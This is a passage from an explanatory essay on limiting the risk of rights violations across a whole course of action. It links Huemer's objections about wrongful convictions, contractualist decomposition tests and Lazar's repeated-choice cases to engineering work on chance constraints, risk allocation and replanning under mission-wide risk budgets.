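Huemer grants that the proposal may seem plausible for pairs of acts, but he doesn't find it plausible for policies that cover a great many acts. If t is 1%, the proposal forbids even his policy of convicting only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%, because a million independent convictions near that bound would almost certainly include a wrongful one. Huemer considers this policy more than cautious enough.

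Most defendants might be much more clearly guilty than the policy requires. But even if the average chance of innocence were 1 in a million, a million convictions would carry a 63% risk of at least one mistake. To keep that risk to 1%, the average would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Alternatively, the courts could convict 1,005 people at the 0.001% bound and then stop, but they would have to release the next defendant even if the evidence were just as strong as it was against the others.

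A defender could raise the limit instead, but in this example it would have to be above 99.995%, which would rule out almost no plans. The limit could also reset each year, so that no single year's convictions carry more than a 1% risk. But the chance of at least one wrongful conviction would still pass 50% after 69 years, and anyone with a forbidden plan could spread it over several years.

An absolutist might accept this conclusion and give up on criminal courts. Huemer thinks that if knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, it seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish some innocent people. If so, absolutists were already committed to rejecting criminal courts, even without a limit on the whole course of action. This is still a serious drawback for the limit, since its original purpose was to let judges convict without being certain of guilt.

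### Whose acts count?

A whole-course limit also needs a rule about whose acts belong to the course, and Huemer argues that both obvious answers fail.

If the limit covers everyone's acts together, one person's risky act yesterday can make another person's act wrong today. A jury would have to add the chance of a mistake in its own case to the chance in all the others, so the standard of proof would rise towards certainty with each trial. In a country with a long legal history, the total would have passed any reasonable limit long ago, and no new verdict could lower it.

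Suppose instead that only the agent's own acts count towards a 5% limit. A jury that has never convicted anyone can convict when it is 95% sure of guilt. In Huemer's example, another jury has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent, so it now needs to be about 99% sure. Two defendants could face identical evidence and get different verdicts because of unrelated earlier trials. Even members of the same jury could need different standards, depending on how often they had served, so a defence lawyer would have reason to prefer experienced jurors where verdicts have to be unanimous.

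Counting only one's own acts fits absolutism, which prohibits committing violations oneself, not letting them happen. But it gives the courts an easy way around the limit. If nobody ever sits on more than one jury, every jury can convict when the probability of guilt is 95%, and a million convictions could punish 50,000 innocent people on average. Treating the state as a single agent would prevent this, but then the courts would have to stop convicting people almost immediately.

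### Risks already run

If new evidence later proves that the person the second jury convicted is guilty, it isn't obvious whether the jury should still count the 4%.

If the limit applies to the probability, on present evidence, that the whole course of action contains a violation, the 4% disappears and the jury can go back to the 95% standard. But an agent that always learned the outcome of each act before taking the next could take a risk of t each time, so the total risk could build up just as it does under a per-action limit.

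If the limit applies instead to each risk as it stood when the agent took it, the 4% counts permanently. Then a jury with a spotless record has to be more careful than a new one, although neither has harmed anyone. Tarsney treats this as the drawback of rejecting the third step of his Anti-Absolutist Sorites. Dougherty's reasoning about the gas also counts against applying the limit this way, since past luck doesn't change today's trouble or risk.

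The new evidence might instead prove that the convicted person was innocent. The probability that the jury's record contains a violation would then be 100%, even if the jury acquitted everyone from now on. Every option would exceed the limit, so a rule limiting the chance of *any* violation could no longer guide the jury. To do so, the rule would have to count violations or disregard past ones.

Philosophers of war similarly disagree about whether lives already lost should affect the decision to continue. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) discusses the view of Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf that a war has a "proportionality budget", fixed at the start, and that no further sacrifices are permissible once it is used up. In Lazar's example, a killer called Anton makes someone repeatedly decide whether to flip a coin on which people's lives depend. A fixed budget would forbid a second flip if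 the first came up tails, which Lazar thinks is too severe. Jeff McMahan generally takes the opposite view, that only what lies ahead matters, though he tentatively allows that earlier deaths can give people a reason to go on, so that the dead won't have died in vain.

In the lecture *Ethics and Expectations*, Lazar describes another repeated choice. If the agent does nothing, a trolley kills whoever is on the main track. If the agent pulls a lever, the trolley goes at random onto either a side track, where it stops, or a loop, where it kills whoever is there and then returns to the lever. By then, a villain has put new people on the loop.

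Suppose two people are on the main track, one is on the loop and nobody is on the side track, and the lever works like a fair coin. An agent that keeps pulling until the trolley stops will kill one person on average (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1), whereas doing nothing lets two people die.

Suppose the first pull kills someone. An agent with a budget of one death has to leave the lever alone, and two more people die. An agent that considers only future deaths will pull again, because it faces the same choice as before. But it will reason the same way after every death, so no number of deaths would make it stop. A limit on the chance of killing anyone wouldn't stop it either. Pulling until the trolley stops has a 50% chance of killing somebody, the same as pulling once, because a second pull happens only after a death.

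### Choices still to come

A whole-course limit also covers acts that the agent hasn't yet done, which are harder to count because the agent can still change them. Suppose t is 10%, and a judge tries a gang leader on Monday and a pickpocket on Tuesday. Each has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, so convicting both carries an 11.6% risk of convicting at least one innocent person. Convicting the gang leader would do far more good. To set past risk aside, suppose that a verdict's risk stops counting toward the limit once the judge has given the verdict.

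| How the judge decides | Gang leader (Monday) | Pickpocket (Tuesday) | Total risk, seen from Monday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted: considers only the next verdict | Convicts | Convicts | 11.6% |
| Predictive: adds the verdicts he expects to give later | Acquits | Convicts | 6% |
| Resolute: adopts a plan and keeps to it | Convicts | Acquits | 6% |

The short-sighted judge breaks the whole-course limit without noticing. The predictive judge knows that on Tuesday he will treat Monday's verdict as past and convict the pickpocket. If he also convicted the gang leader on Monday, the total risk would be 11.6%, which is over the limit, so he acquits the gang leader. The resolute judge chooses the best plan within the limit and sticks to it. On Tuesday he acquits the pickpocket, even though he could by then convict him without exceeding the limit.

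*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) defines a resolute agent as one that evaluates complete plans when adopting one and then carries out its plan, even when it could do better by departing from it. In the paper's simple game, agents first accept a contract and then perform it. Keeping the contract is rational for a resolute agent because the others would not have agreed if they had expected a breach.

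The judge has no such partner. His only reason to acquit the pickpocket is that he counted on doing so when he convicted the gang leader, and that has no bearing on whether the pickpocket is guilty. Tenenbaum and Raffman had a similar doubt about the self-torturer, who gains by going one setting past his planned stopping point.

A plan also does no good if the judge won't keep to it. If he convicts on Monday because he intends to acquit on Tuesday, but then convicts on Tuesday too, he gets the same result as the short-sighted judge. Philosophers called actualists think he should choose on Monday based on what he will actually do later, while possibilists think he should choose based on what he could do. Lazar notes that repeated choices like Anton's raise this dispute, but doesn't try to settle it.

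If past verdicts count, even the short-sighted judge stays under the limit. If he convicts the gang leader first, he must then acquit the pickpocket. But if the pickpocket's trial comes first, he convicts the pickpocket and then has to acquit the gang leader. A judge who also looked ahead would save the allowed risk for the more important case, and engineers have worked out in detail how to divide such a risk budget. An agent that remembers the risks it has taken can therefore stay under the limit as long as it still has a safe option, such as acquittal, but it needs foresight to allocate the risk well.

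Regulators have the same two needs. Under the version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not put off cost-effective protection just because the science is uncertain. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) examines stricter versions that could serve as rules for choosing between policies. Under one of them, a policy that keeps the likelihood of a catastrophe below some threshold is always better than one that doesn't. Below the threshold, other benefits can make up for some extra risk. A regulator can apply this rule without exact probabilities, as long as she can judge that one outcome is more likely than another.

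Stefánsson proves that the threshold rule conflicts with a condition he calls Sub-alternative Dominance. Under this condition, an option that is at least as good as another in every part should be at least as good overall, provided that the parts don't affect one another. For example, if you would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, you should prefer Boston overall. But the threshold rule can approve each of a set of farm chemicals and reject the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact. A regulator therefore can't safely judge each chemical when a farmer applies to use it. She would have to consider, all at once, every chemical that anyone might ever seek approval for, which Stefánsson thinks is clearly infeasible.

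Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, describes this as a need to foresee all future decisions and recall all past ones. He adds that many other rules run into similar trouble when trivial harms add up. Foresight is less strictly needed than memory, though, because a regulator who only kept a running total could still refuse any chemical that would take the total over the threshold. The chemicals that came first would then use up the allowance whether or not they were the most useful, as the pickpocket did.

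A different version of the precautionary rule ignores small *differences* in risk, and it gives even stranger results. Suppose it ignores any increase of less than one percentage point, and each bolt the thief steals raises the chance of a bridge collapse by 0.9 points. The rule can rank stealing one bolt above stealing none, and stealing two above stealing one, because each theft brings in money and adds less than one point of risk. But it ranks stealing none above stealing two, because two thefts add 1.8 points. Stefánsson proves that a rule of this kind can't avoid such conflicts if it lets benefits make up for any increase in the risk of catastrophe at all.

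### Judging a plan by its stages

In 2015, Johann Frick proposed a test that works in the opposite direction, by breaking a plan into parts. Frick defends a form of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In Frick's version, people's objections to a risky principle depend on the prospects it gives them beforehand. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, illustrates the problem with a rule that selects a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments against their will. Beforehand, everyone can expect to gain more from the medical advances than they risk losing, so nobody seems to have a good objection.

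Frick answers with the decomposition test. As Suikkanen reports it, a principle for an activity with several stages is acceptable only if the voluntary actions at every stage can be justified to each person at that time. The experiments fail the test because, when they begin, the subject is a particular person who faces certain harm, not just a small risk of it.

The words "only if" make passing the test a necessary condition, so a plan that passes may still be wrong for some other reason. But the test itself gives no reason to object to a long series of acceptable acts. If each of the judge's 100 defendants faces a 0.9% risk of wrongful punishment, the convictions pass at every stage, although the chance that at least one defendant is wrongly punished is 59.5%.

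A plan can also satisfy a whole-course limit and fail the decomposition test. Suppose a hospital will experiment on an unwilling patient only if a certain epidemic breaks out, which has a 0.5% chance of happening. The plan's total risk of a violation is then 0.5%, which is within a 1% limit. But if the epidemic breaks out, a hospital that follows through on its plan is certain to commit a violation. An absolutist therefore needs a limit on single acts as well as a limit on the whole course.

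*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case from Michael Otsuka that divides contractualists. A government can avert a disaster in two ways. In the first, a man called Bob Johnson will lose a leg. The second puts 40 million Californians under a giant roulette wheel, whose ball will kill exactly one of them. Steuwer thinks the government may use the wheel, because each Californian faces only a 1 in 40 million risk, but Otsuka thinks it should spare the Californians. The table is based on Steuwer's view of risks this small, and adds a version in which an official has to release the ball after the wheel has stopped.

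| Plan | Total risk of a violation | 1% whole-course limit | Decomposition test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convict 100 defendants, each with a 0.9% chance of innocence | 59.5% | Fails | Passes |
| Experiment on an unwilling patient if the epidemic comes | 0.5% | Passes | Fails |
| Start a wheel that selects and kills one Californian | 100% | Fails | Passes |
| Start a wheel that selects one Californian, then release the ball | 100% | Fails | Fails |

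The two wheels kill the same number of people and give everyone the same chance of dying. They differ only in whether somebody acts after the victim is known. An agent can therefore make a plan pass the decomposition test by automating its last stage, which merges steps instead of splitting them.

The verdict can also change because of what the agent learns along the way. In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. Another leaves each child with an independent 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise protects them completely. Frick prefers the riskier vaccine, although it will lead to about 1,000 deaths, because it gives each child better prospects.

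*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) adds two more vaccines. Each is certain to fail for 1,000 children and protect the rest, but a computer failure has erased the test results showing which children it would fail. The two vaccines almost certainly fail for different children. Suppose officials choose one and then, before giving any injections, recover the names of the children it can't save. Rüger thinks they should carry on, because switching to the other vaccine would be a pointless second lottery that favoured one group of doomed children over another. But the officials can no longer justify the injections to the 1,000 named children by pointing to good odds. The decomposition test therefore requires them to stop, yet it still allows the other vaccine, which would let just as many children die.

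## How do engineers limit the risk of a whole plan?

Engineers routinely limit the risk of a whole plan, for example by capping the chance that a cargo spacecraft strays off course at any point in its approach to a space station. They then have to divide one allowance of risk among many steps. They usually give each step its own limit, chosen to keep the total risk within that allowance.

### Constraints on one step and on all of them

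The field began with industrial planning. A company deciding how much heating oil to produce can't be certain of meeting demand in a cold winter, but it can look for the cheapest plan that meets demand with at least a stated probability. This requirement is called a chance constraint. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019), a review of the field, traces the first such problem to 1958. A year later, *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented a method for planning over time under uncertainty.

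Suppose a plan has n steps, and let C_i mean that no violation happens at step i. An individual chance constraint limits the risk of a single step:

P(C_i) ≥ 1 − d_i.

A joint chance constraint limits the risk that anything goes wrong at any step:

P(C_1 and C_2 and … and C_n) ≥ 1 − D.

Miller and Wagner (1965) studied joint constraints in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*. A per-action limit is a set of individual constraints, each with bound t, and a whole-course limit is a joint constraint with D = t.

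A plan that meets the joint constraint also meets every individual constraint with the same bound, because the whole plan is at least as likely to go wrong as any one of its steps. The reverse doesn't hold. Each of the judge's 100 convictions meets a 1% limit, but the total risk is 59.5% if the cases are independent.

### Dividing a risk budget

The standard fix starts with a limit D on the risk of the whole plan, called the risk budget. Engineers give each step i its own limit d_i, chosen so that the limits add up to at most D. The union bound then guarantees that the plan meets the joint constraint, whether or not the steps are independent.

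Engineers split the risk this way because the joint probability is very hard to calculate directly. It depends on how the errors at all the steps vary together, and Geng and Xie point out that the general calculation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An individual constraint is much easier to handle. Suppose a vehicle's position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Its planned path has to stay 2.58 metres from a wall to keep the chance of hitting it at 0.5%. Each bound d_i becomes a safety margin in this way, and a smaller bound requires a wider margin.

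Suppose this vehicle has a 5% risk budget for a ten-step trip. It could take a shortcut through a gap that leaves 2.5 metres on either side. It would spend two steps in the gap and the other eight in the open, at least 4 metres from any obstacle.

| | Each of the 2 steps in the gap | Each of the 8 steps in the open | All 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of hitting something | 1.24% | at most 0.006% | at most 2.5% |
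| Bounds under an equal division | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Bounds under an uneven division | 2% | 0.125% | 5% |

The equal division rules out the shortcut, although the whole trip would use only about half the budget. It gives the eight open steps 4% in total, and they would use almost none of it. The uneven division moves most of the budget to the gap, so the vehicle can take the shortcut under the same guarantee.

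In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced risk allocation, a method for finding the best way to divide a plan's allowed risk among its steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) explains the idea with a racing car. The driver wants to finish quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner and wide margins elsewhere.

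A planning program can do the same by choosing the bounds together with the path. It looks for the combination that minimises a quantity such as fuel use while keeping the sum of the bounds at or below D. Raising a step's bound narrows the margin less when the bound is already high. In the example above, raising it from 0.5% to 1% narrows the margin by 25 centimetres, but raising it from 2% to 2.5% narrows it by only 9 centimetres. The program can therefore keep moving risk to the steps where it saves the most, until no further move helps. No step can have a bound of exactly zero, because a bell curve has no largest possible error, so the margin would have to be infinite.

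Obstacles make the search harder because the vehicle has to pass each one on one side or the other, and a path halfway between two good routes may hit the obstacle. Ono and colleagues' program searches the possible combinations of sides and discards any group of combinations that can't contain a better plan than the best one found so far.

Dividing a risk budget unevenly is harder to defend when the steps affect different people. A vehicle can pass one rock more closely than another without treating anyone unfairly, but a court that divided its risk budget unevenly would convict some defendants on weaker evidence than others because their convictions did more good. Equal bounds would treat the defendants alike, but would waste any part of the risk budget left unused in the clearest cases.

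### What the experiments found

Ono and colleagues tested their method in simulation. A vehicle had ten steps to reach a goal while avoiding a square obstacle, and the total chance of a violation could not exceed 1%. They placed the obstacle at random 100 times, planned a path each time, and estimated the path's true risk by simulating it a million times. They scored each path by how hard the vehicle had to accelerate, with lower scores being better.

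| Method | Average chance of a violation | Average cost | Average computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised division | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
| Equal division | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
| Planning from 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

The optimised division gave a lower-cost path than the equal one in all 100 cases, by about 8% on average. The equal division left 98% of the risk budget unused, while the optimised division left only about 4%. Both methods use the union bound, so the bound itself can't be why the equal division left so much unused. The sampling method had the lowest cost, but only because its plans broke the limit.

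Ono and colleagues also tried a planner with no risk limit, which added a fixed penalty whenever the vehicle was inside the obstacle. This is close to Huemer's proposal to give a violation a finite weight. With a penalty of 1, the planner always routed the vehicle straight through the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, the chance of a collision ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was. Even with a penalty of 100, it reached 12% in the worst case. A penalty can't guarantee that the risk will stay below a given figure. Someone who favours weighing could reply that driving through is the right choice if a collision matters that little, and Ono and colleagues grant that penalties suit people who care mainly about how bad a failure would be.

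In another test, a small aircraft flew from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts with three separate risk limits: 10% for using the wrong airport or runway, 10% for missing the scenery that the passengers wanted to see, and 0.01% for entering a no-fly zone. This matches the suggestion that an absolutist should have a different limit for each prohibition. An older planner that ignored uncertainty had a 23% to 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone, while the new one kept the chance below 0.003%. The new planner did 11% to 14% worse on the quantity it was meant to minimize.

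Limiting risk required an even smaller sacrifice in a simulated approach to the International Space Station by a Japanese cargo craft. The craft had to stay in the zone where its laser navigation worked and reach each stage of the approach on time. The probability of violating each requirement could be at most 0.5% over all 40 steps. The planner that ignored uncertainty was almost certain to fail. Risk allocation reduced the two risks to 0.24% and 0.29% while using about 0.3% more fuel. A cautious fixed path down the middle of the safe zone was safer still, but it used 19% more fuel than risk allocation.

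### When several steps fail together

Suppose a plan's 5% risk budget is split evenly across ten steps, and each step has the full 0.5% chance of a violation. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 4.89%, so the union bound overestimates the risk by only 0.11 percentage points. If a violation at one step always comes with violations at all the others, the chance is 0.5%, and nine tenths of the budget goes unused.

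If the limits for the steps must add up to no more than the limit for the whole plan, engineers may have to reject a safe plan when one fault can affect many steps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a vehicle's compass is faulty. If it is, the vehicle will be off its route at every one of the ten steps, and otherwise it will stay on the route throughout. The true risk of leaving the route is 1%, well within a limit of 5% for the whole trip. But each step needs a limit of at least 1%, and ten such limits add up to 10%, so the trip is ruled out however the 5% is divided.

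Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are closer to the favourable end, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle usually doesn't hit another. The results in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard 2019) are less encouraging. In their simulation, a controller had to keep two weights, joined by a spring and a damper, on one side of a line for 20 steps while random forces pushed one of them. Each push affects the positions for many steps, so the errors are strongly correlated.

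When the controller was allowed a 40% chance of crossing the line, the plan based on the union bound had only about a 4% chance of crossing it, and when it was allowed 20%, the plan's risk was about 2%. The division of the budget was optimised in both cases, so a poor division doesn't explain the gap. These limits are much laxer than most engineers would choose, and the bound wastes more of the budget at high risks even when the steps are independent. But if the 40 constraints (one for each weight at each step) had been independent and had used up a 40% budget, the total risk would have been at least 33%, so most of the gap comes from correlation between the constraints.

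Li and colleagues reduce this waste by describing the correlated errors as mixtures of independent ones. They choose a range for each independent error so that all of them stay within their ranges with the required probability. Because these errors are independent, they can calculate that probability by multiplying the individual probabilities, without using the union bound. The plan then has to stay safe even if every error is at the worst end of its range. In the simulation with the weights, this raised the plan's actual risk from 4% to 23%, under the 40% limit, and lowered the quantity being minimized by 18%. The method is still cautious, and in a second example with an aircraft it took nearly three times as long to compute.

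Correlation also affects how finely a planner should divide time. Ono and colleagues' program checks for collisions only at fixed moments, and in one of their tests the path seems to cut across an obstacle between two of them. Checking more often would catch this, but the union bound would then count nearly the same risk many times. If a 5% risk budget is divided equally among the checks, the vehicle with 1-metre errors needs a margin of 2.58 metres for ten checks and 3.89 metres for a thousand, although the extra checks don't make a collision more likely. Engineers can instead keep the longer intervals and tighten the constraints to allow for what happens between checks.

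### Calculating or sampling the joint risk

Some problems have a structure that lets planners avoid the union bound or use it less. According to *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints*, Miller and Wagner had shown how to turn a joint constraint into an ordinary optimisation problem when the random quantities on its right-hand side, such as customers' demands, are independent. Planners can then multiply the probabilities of meeting each constraint to get the probability of meeting them all.

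In other problems, some outcomes exclude one another. For example, another car may brake, turn or carry on, but it will do only one of these at a given moment. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) arranges these possible futures in a branching tree. Adding the risks of different branches at the same moment then gives the exact total, so the method needs the union bound only to combine risks from different moments.

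A computer can also calculate the joint risk of a small system by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The description of each situation has to include whether a violation has already happened. The chance of at least one violation is then the chance of finishing in a situation where one has happened. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) use an enlarged description of the situation in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. When positions vary continuously, the computer has to approximate them with a grid, and the paper gives bounds on how much this can affect safety.

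Schmid and colleagues also identify a problem that an exact calculation doesn't solve. Planners usually minimise an average, such as battery use, over all possible runs, including those that end in a violation, so a failure that uses little can improve the average. Suppose a drone uses 100 units of battery on each safe delivery and has a 5% limit on crashes. If it deliberately crashed on take-off whenever the wind came from a direction that occurs 5% of the time, its average use would fall to 95 units, and it would still respect the limit. They prevent this by averaging over the safe runs only. An agent that followed the threshold view would have another reason not to crash, since it weighs the harm of a violation even when the risk is below t.

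The most general alternative is sampling. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version. The planner draws many random examples of what might happen during the whole plan, such as complete histories of the wind, and looks for the cheapest plan that stays safe in a large enough share of them. Each example covers every step, so the planner doesn't have to handle correlation between steps separately.

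A plan chosen this way can fit the sample too closely. In Ono and colleagues' test, with a 1% limit and 100 samples, a plan had to be safe in all 100. The optimal plan under that rule ran as close to danger as those samples allowed, and it failed in about 12% of a million new simulations. With 300 samples, one problem took over an hour to solve, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory. Li and colleagues add that the number of samples needed grows very quickly as the required probability of safety approaches 1, and an absolutist would want it close to 1.

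Sampling can also handle limits on something other than the chance of even one violation. An ordinary joint constraint requires every condition to hold at once, which Ovalle and colleagues note may be stricter than necessary. A distribution company might be satisfied if it can supply most of its customers, so they let planners specify which combinations of failures are acceptable. A court could limit the chance of five or more wrongful convictions. The judge with 100 independent cases and a 0.9% chance of innocence in each would then have a risk of only about 0.2%. This limit would make a large court system easier to run, but an absolutist would be unlikely to accept it because it doesn't restrict the chance of convicting one to four innocent people.

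### Recent work on choosing the division

Engineers still often divide the allowed risk equally, although this is wasteful. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) uses a constant division, which it calls the standard approximation, but notes that a two-step method could optimise the division along with the controller.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares three ways to divide the same budget in a simple problem where a controller pushes a system's output as high as possible without exceeding a limit.

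| Division of the budget | Average final output | Average chance of exceeding the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More risk at later steps | 0.419 | 1.74% |
| Equal | 0.400 | 1.23% |
| More risk at earlier steps | 0.292 | 0.25% |

Keeping the risk budget for later steps gives the best performance, presumably because the output comes closest to the limit then. It also leads to about seven times as many violations as using the budget early. Optimising how the budget is divided therefore lets an agent use more of the risk it is allowed. An agent that maximises benefit under a per-action limit similarly tends to move towards that limit, but a divided budget still caps the total risk.

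The best way to divide the risk can also change during a trip, as a vehicle approaches one obstacle and leaves another behind. Barbosa and Löfberg therefore recalculate the division at every time step, along with the rule for correcting the vehicle's errors. The two choices affect each other, because a vehicle that corrects its errors well needs a smaller margin for the same risk. Optimising both at once is difficult, and earlier methods that alternated between them could fail to converge on an answer. Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a list of correction rules in advance, so the program only has to pick one while it divides the risk.

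In their simulation, a vehicle had to avoid an obstacle, with a 15% risk budget over the next ten steps and 125 correction rules to choose from. Their fastest version averaged 0.35 seconds per decision, compared with 224 seconds for solving the problem separately for every rule. That may still be too slow for real use, since the vehicle's model advances in intervals of 0.1 (probably seconds).

Their program can also penalize risk that is within the limit. With a low penalty, the vehicle took a short path close to the obstacle, and with a penalty ten times as high it took a longer and safer one. This gives the agent a reason to take less risk than the limit allows, which a limit alone doesn't. But Barbosa and Löfberg don't address whether a vehicle that has an acceptable plan now will still have one when it next recalculates.

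## What happens to the limit when the agent plans again as it goes?

A vehicle that replans at every step has to set how much risk each new plan may carry. If every plan gets the full allowance, the total risk over the trip can exceed the limit.

Suppose an agent has to make 1,000 moves and plans them ten at a time, with a 1% limit on the chance of a violation over the whole course of each plan. Even if every plan meets that limit, the agent makes 100 plans, and if their risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation can reach 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. A 1% limit on each action allows the same total over 100 actions, so the only difference is that each limit here covers ten moves instead of one.

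Many controllers renew the allowance more often than that. In model predictive control, as Barbosa and Löfberg describe it, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from wherever the system ends up. Their vehicle may take a 15% risk over the next ten steps, and this allowance resets to 15% after each step. If every plan spread the risk evenly, the vehicle would take a 1.5% risk per step, or about 14% over ten independent steps, which is close to what the designer intended. But the limit also allows a plan that puts almost all of the 15% on its first step. An agent that made such a plan every time would have about an 80% chance of a violation within ten steps.

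The term "joint chance constraint" can hide this problem. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, point out that engineers use it for a limit on a single moment, on a whole mission, or on only the steps in a controller's current plan, which typically cover less than the mission. They prefer the term "mission-wide" for a limit on the whole mission, and they knew of no replanning controller that strictly guaranteed such a limit.

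Planning to the end each time doesn't keep the total risk within 1% if every new plan is allowed the full 1%. The agent can take that risk on every move and always plan to be safe afterwards, much as it could under Brorholt and colleagues' shield.

### Carrying the remaining budget forward

The simplest fix is for the agent to keep track of how much risk it has taken. It starts with a budget of 1%, subtracts the risk of each move as it makes it, and plans the rest of the mission within what is left. If the first ten moves use 0.2%, the other 990 have to share 0.8%. By the union bound, the total risk can't exceed 1%, even if the agent chooses each risk based on what has happened so far. The guarantee holds only if the agent counts risks that turned out to be harmless, whether or not we think they still matter morally.

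The remaining budget then becomes part of the agent's "state", the information it bases its next choice on. Two vehicles at the same spot, facing the same obstacles, may have to act differently because one has already used most of its budget.

An agent can have some of its risk budget left but too little to finish what it has started. For example, an agent with 0.2% left may be halfway through a manoeuvre whose safest completion carries a 0.5% risk. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with agents that learn from recorded data, therefore pairs each situation with a remaining budget and counts the pair as feasible only if the agent can keep going within that budget. Under a check like this, an agent would not light a faulty boiler unless its budget covered both the risk of lighting it and the risk of the safest way to deal with it afterwards.

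A running account of risk relies on the union bound, so it wastes some of the budget when several steps would fail together. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, replan without adding up risks. At each step, the controller computes how safe the rest of the mission would be if it kept to its current plan from its actual position. It may switch to a new plan only if the new one is at least that safe. The old plan always meets this condition, so the controller always has a plan it can use. Wang and Gros prove that the mission as a whole is at least as safe as the first plan was.

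The designer can also let each new plan be slightly less safe than the one it replaces. If the mission must be 99% safe and the first plan is 99.5% safe, the later plans can together multiply that 99.5% by 0.995 and still meet the requirement.

### When a good plan looks wrong halfway through

Under this rule, the risk the agent may take goes up and down with its luck. Suppose a ship has a 1% limit on the chance of running aground during a voyage, and there is a 10% chance of a storm. The captain plans to sail through a strait in any weather, with an 8% risk of running aground in a storm and a 0.2% risk in calm weather. Before the ship leaves port, the total risk is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.98%, so the plan meets the limit.

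If the storm comes, the remaining risk is 8%, and a captain who applied the 1% limit again would reject the plan. If the weather is calm, the plan looks too cautious, because a shortcut with a 1% risk would also meet the limit.

| What the captain does after seeing the weather | Risk in a storm | Risk in calm weather | Total risk, seen from port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the original plan | 8% | 0.2% | 0.98% |
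| Applies the 1% limit again and uses all of it | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Keeps the plan in a storm, applies the limit again in calm weather | 8% | 1% | 1.7% |

A captain who replans once, before running any risk, can follow either of the first two policies and stay within the limit. The captain in the last row exceeds the limit, but can reasonably defend each decision at the time, saying in a storm that the plan already allowed for bad weather and in calm weather that a 1% risk is acceptable.

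Economists and engineers call a way of planning time-consistent if the plan that was best at the start is still best whenever the agent plans again. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, show that an agent that only minimises its expected costs can be time-consistent while remembering only its present situation. Such an agent is no longer time-consistent if it must also meet a probability limit and applies the same limit from each new starting point. The captain's original plan balanced the risk in a storm against the risk in calm weather, but once the captain has seen the weather, the calculation includes only one of them.

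Carpentier and colleagues restore consistency by letting each decision depend on both the agent's actual situation and the probability of every situation it might have been in by now. For example, a captain in calm weather still has to account for the storm that might have happened. They acknowledge that calculating with so much information is generally impossible in practice.

Much of planning theory relies on *Bellman's principle*, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses an example by Haviv that seems to violate it, because a policy that is best from the start is no longer best at a later point the agent can reach by following it. A modified form of the principle holds if the agent changes the constraint at that point to account for the slack it used on the way there.

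The problem comes from comparing the probability of a violation with a fixed limit, not from the probability itself. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, cite a theorem that every time-consistent measure of risk can be built by compounding one-step assessments. The probability of a violation has this form, since the risk seen from port is the average of the risks that the captain may face after seeing the weather. That average can be below a 1% limit even when one of the risks in it is 8%.

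Engineers disagree about what an agent should do when no plan from its current position is acceptable. In *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) compare an initial guarantee to an assurance, before a journey, that you probably won't have a puncture. Once you have one, the assurance is useless and you have to fix the tyre. They criticise controllers that respond by planning from a position predicted earlier instead of the real one. Such a controller can accept a position partway through that it would have rejected as a starting point.

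Their own controller always plans from the measured position. If it can't meet its requirements from there, it enlarges the region that counts as safe, by as little as possible. They prove that, on average, the need to do this disappears over time.

*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) describes a controller that works out safety margins in advance and starts each new plan at the position the previous plan predicted. Others object to this approach, but it guarantees that the system's actual path respects a limit over the whole mission, provided the first plan was feasible.

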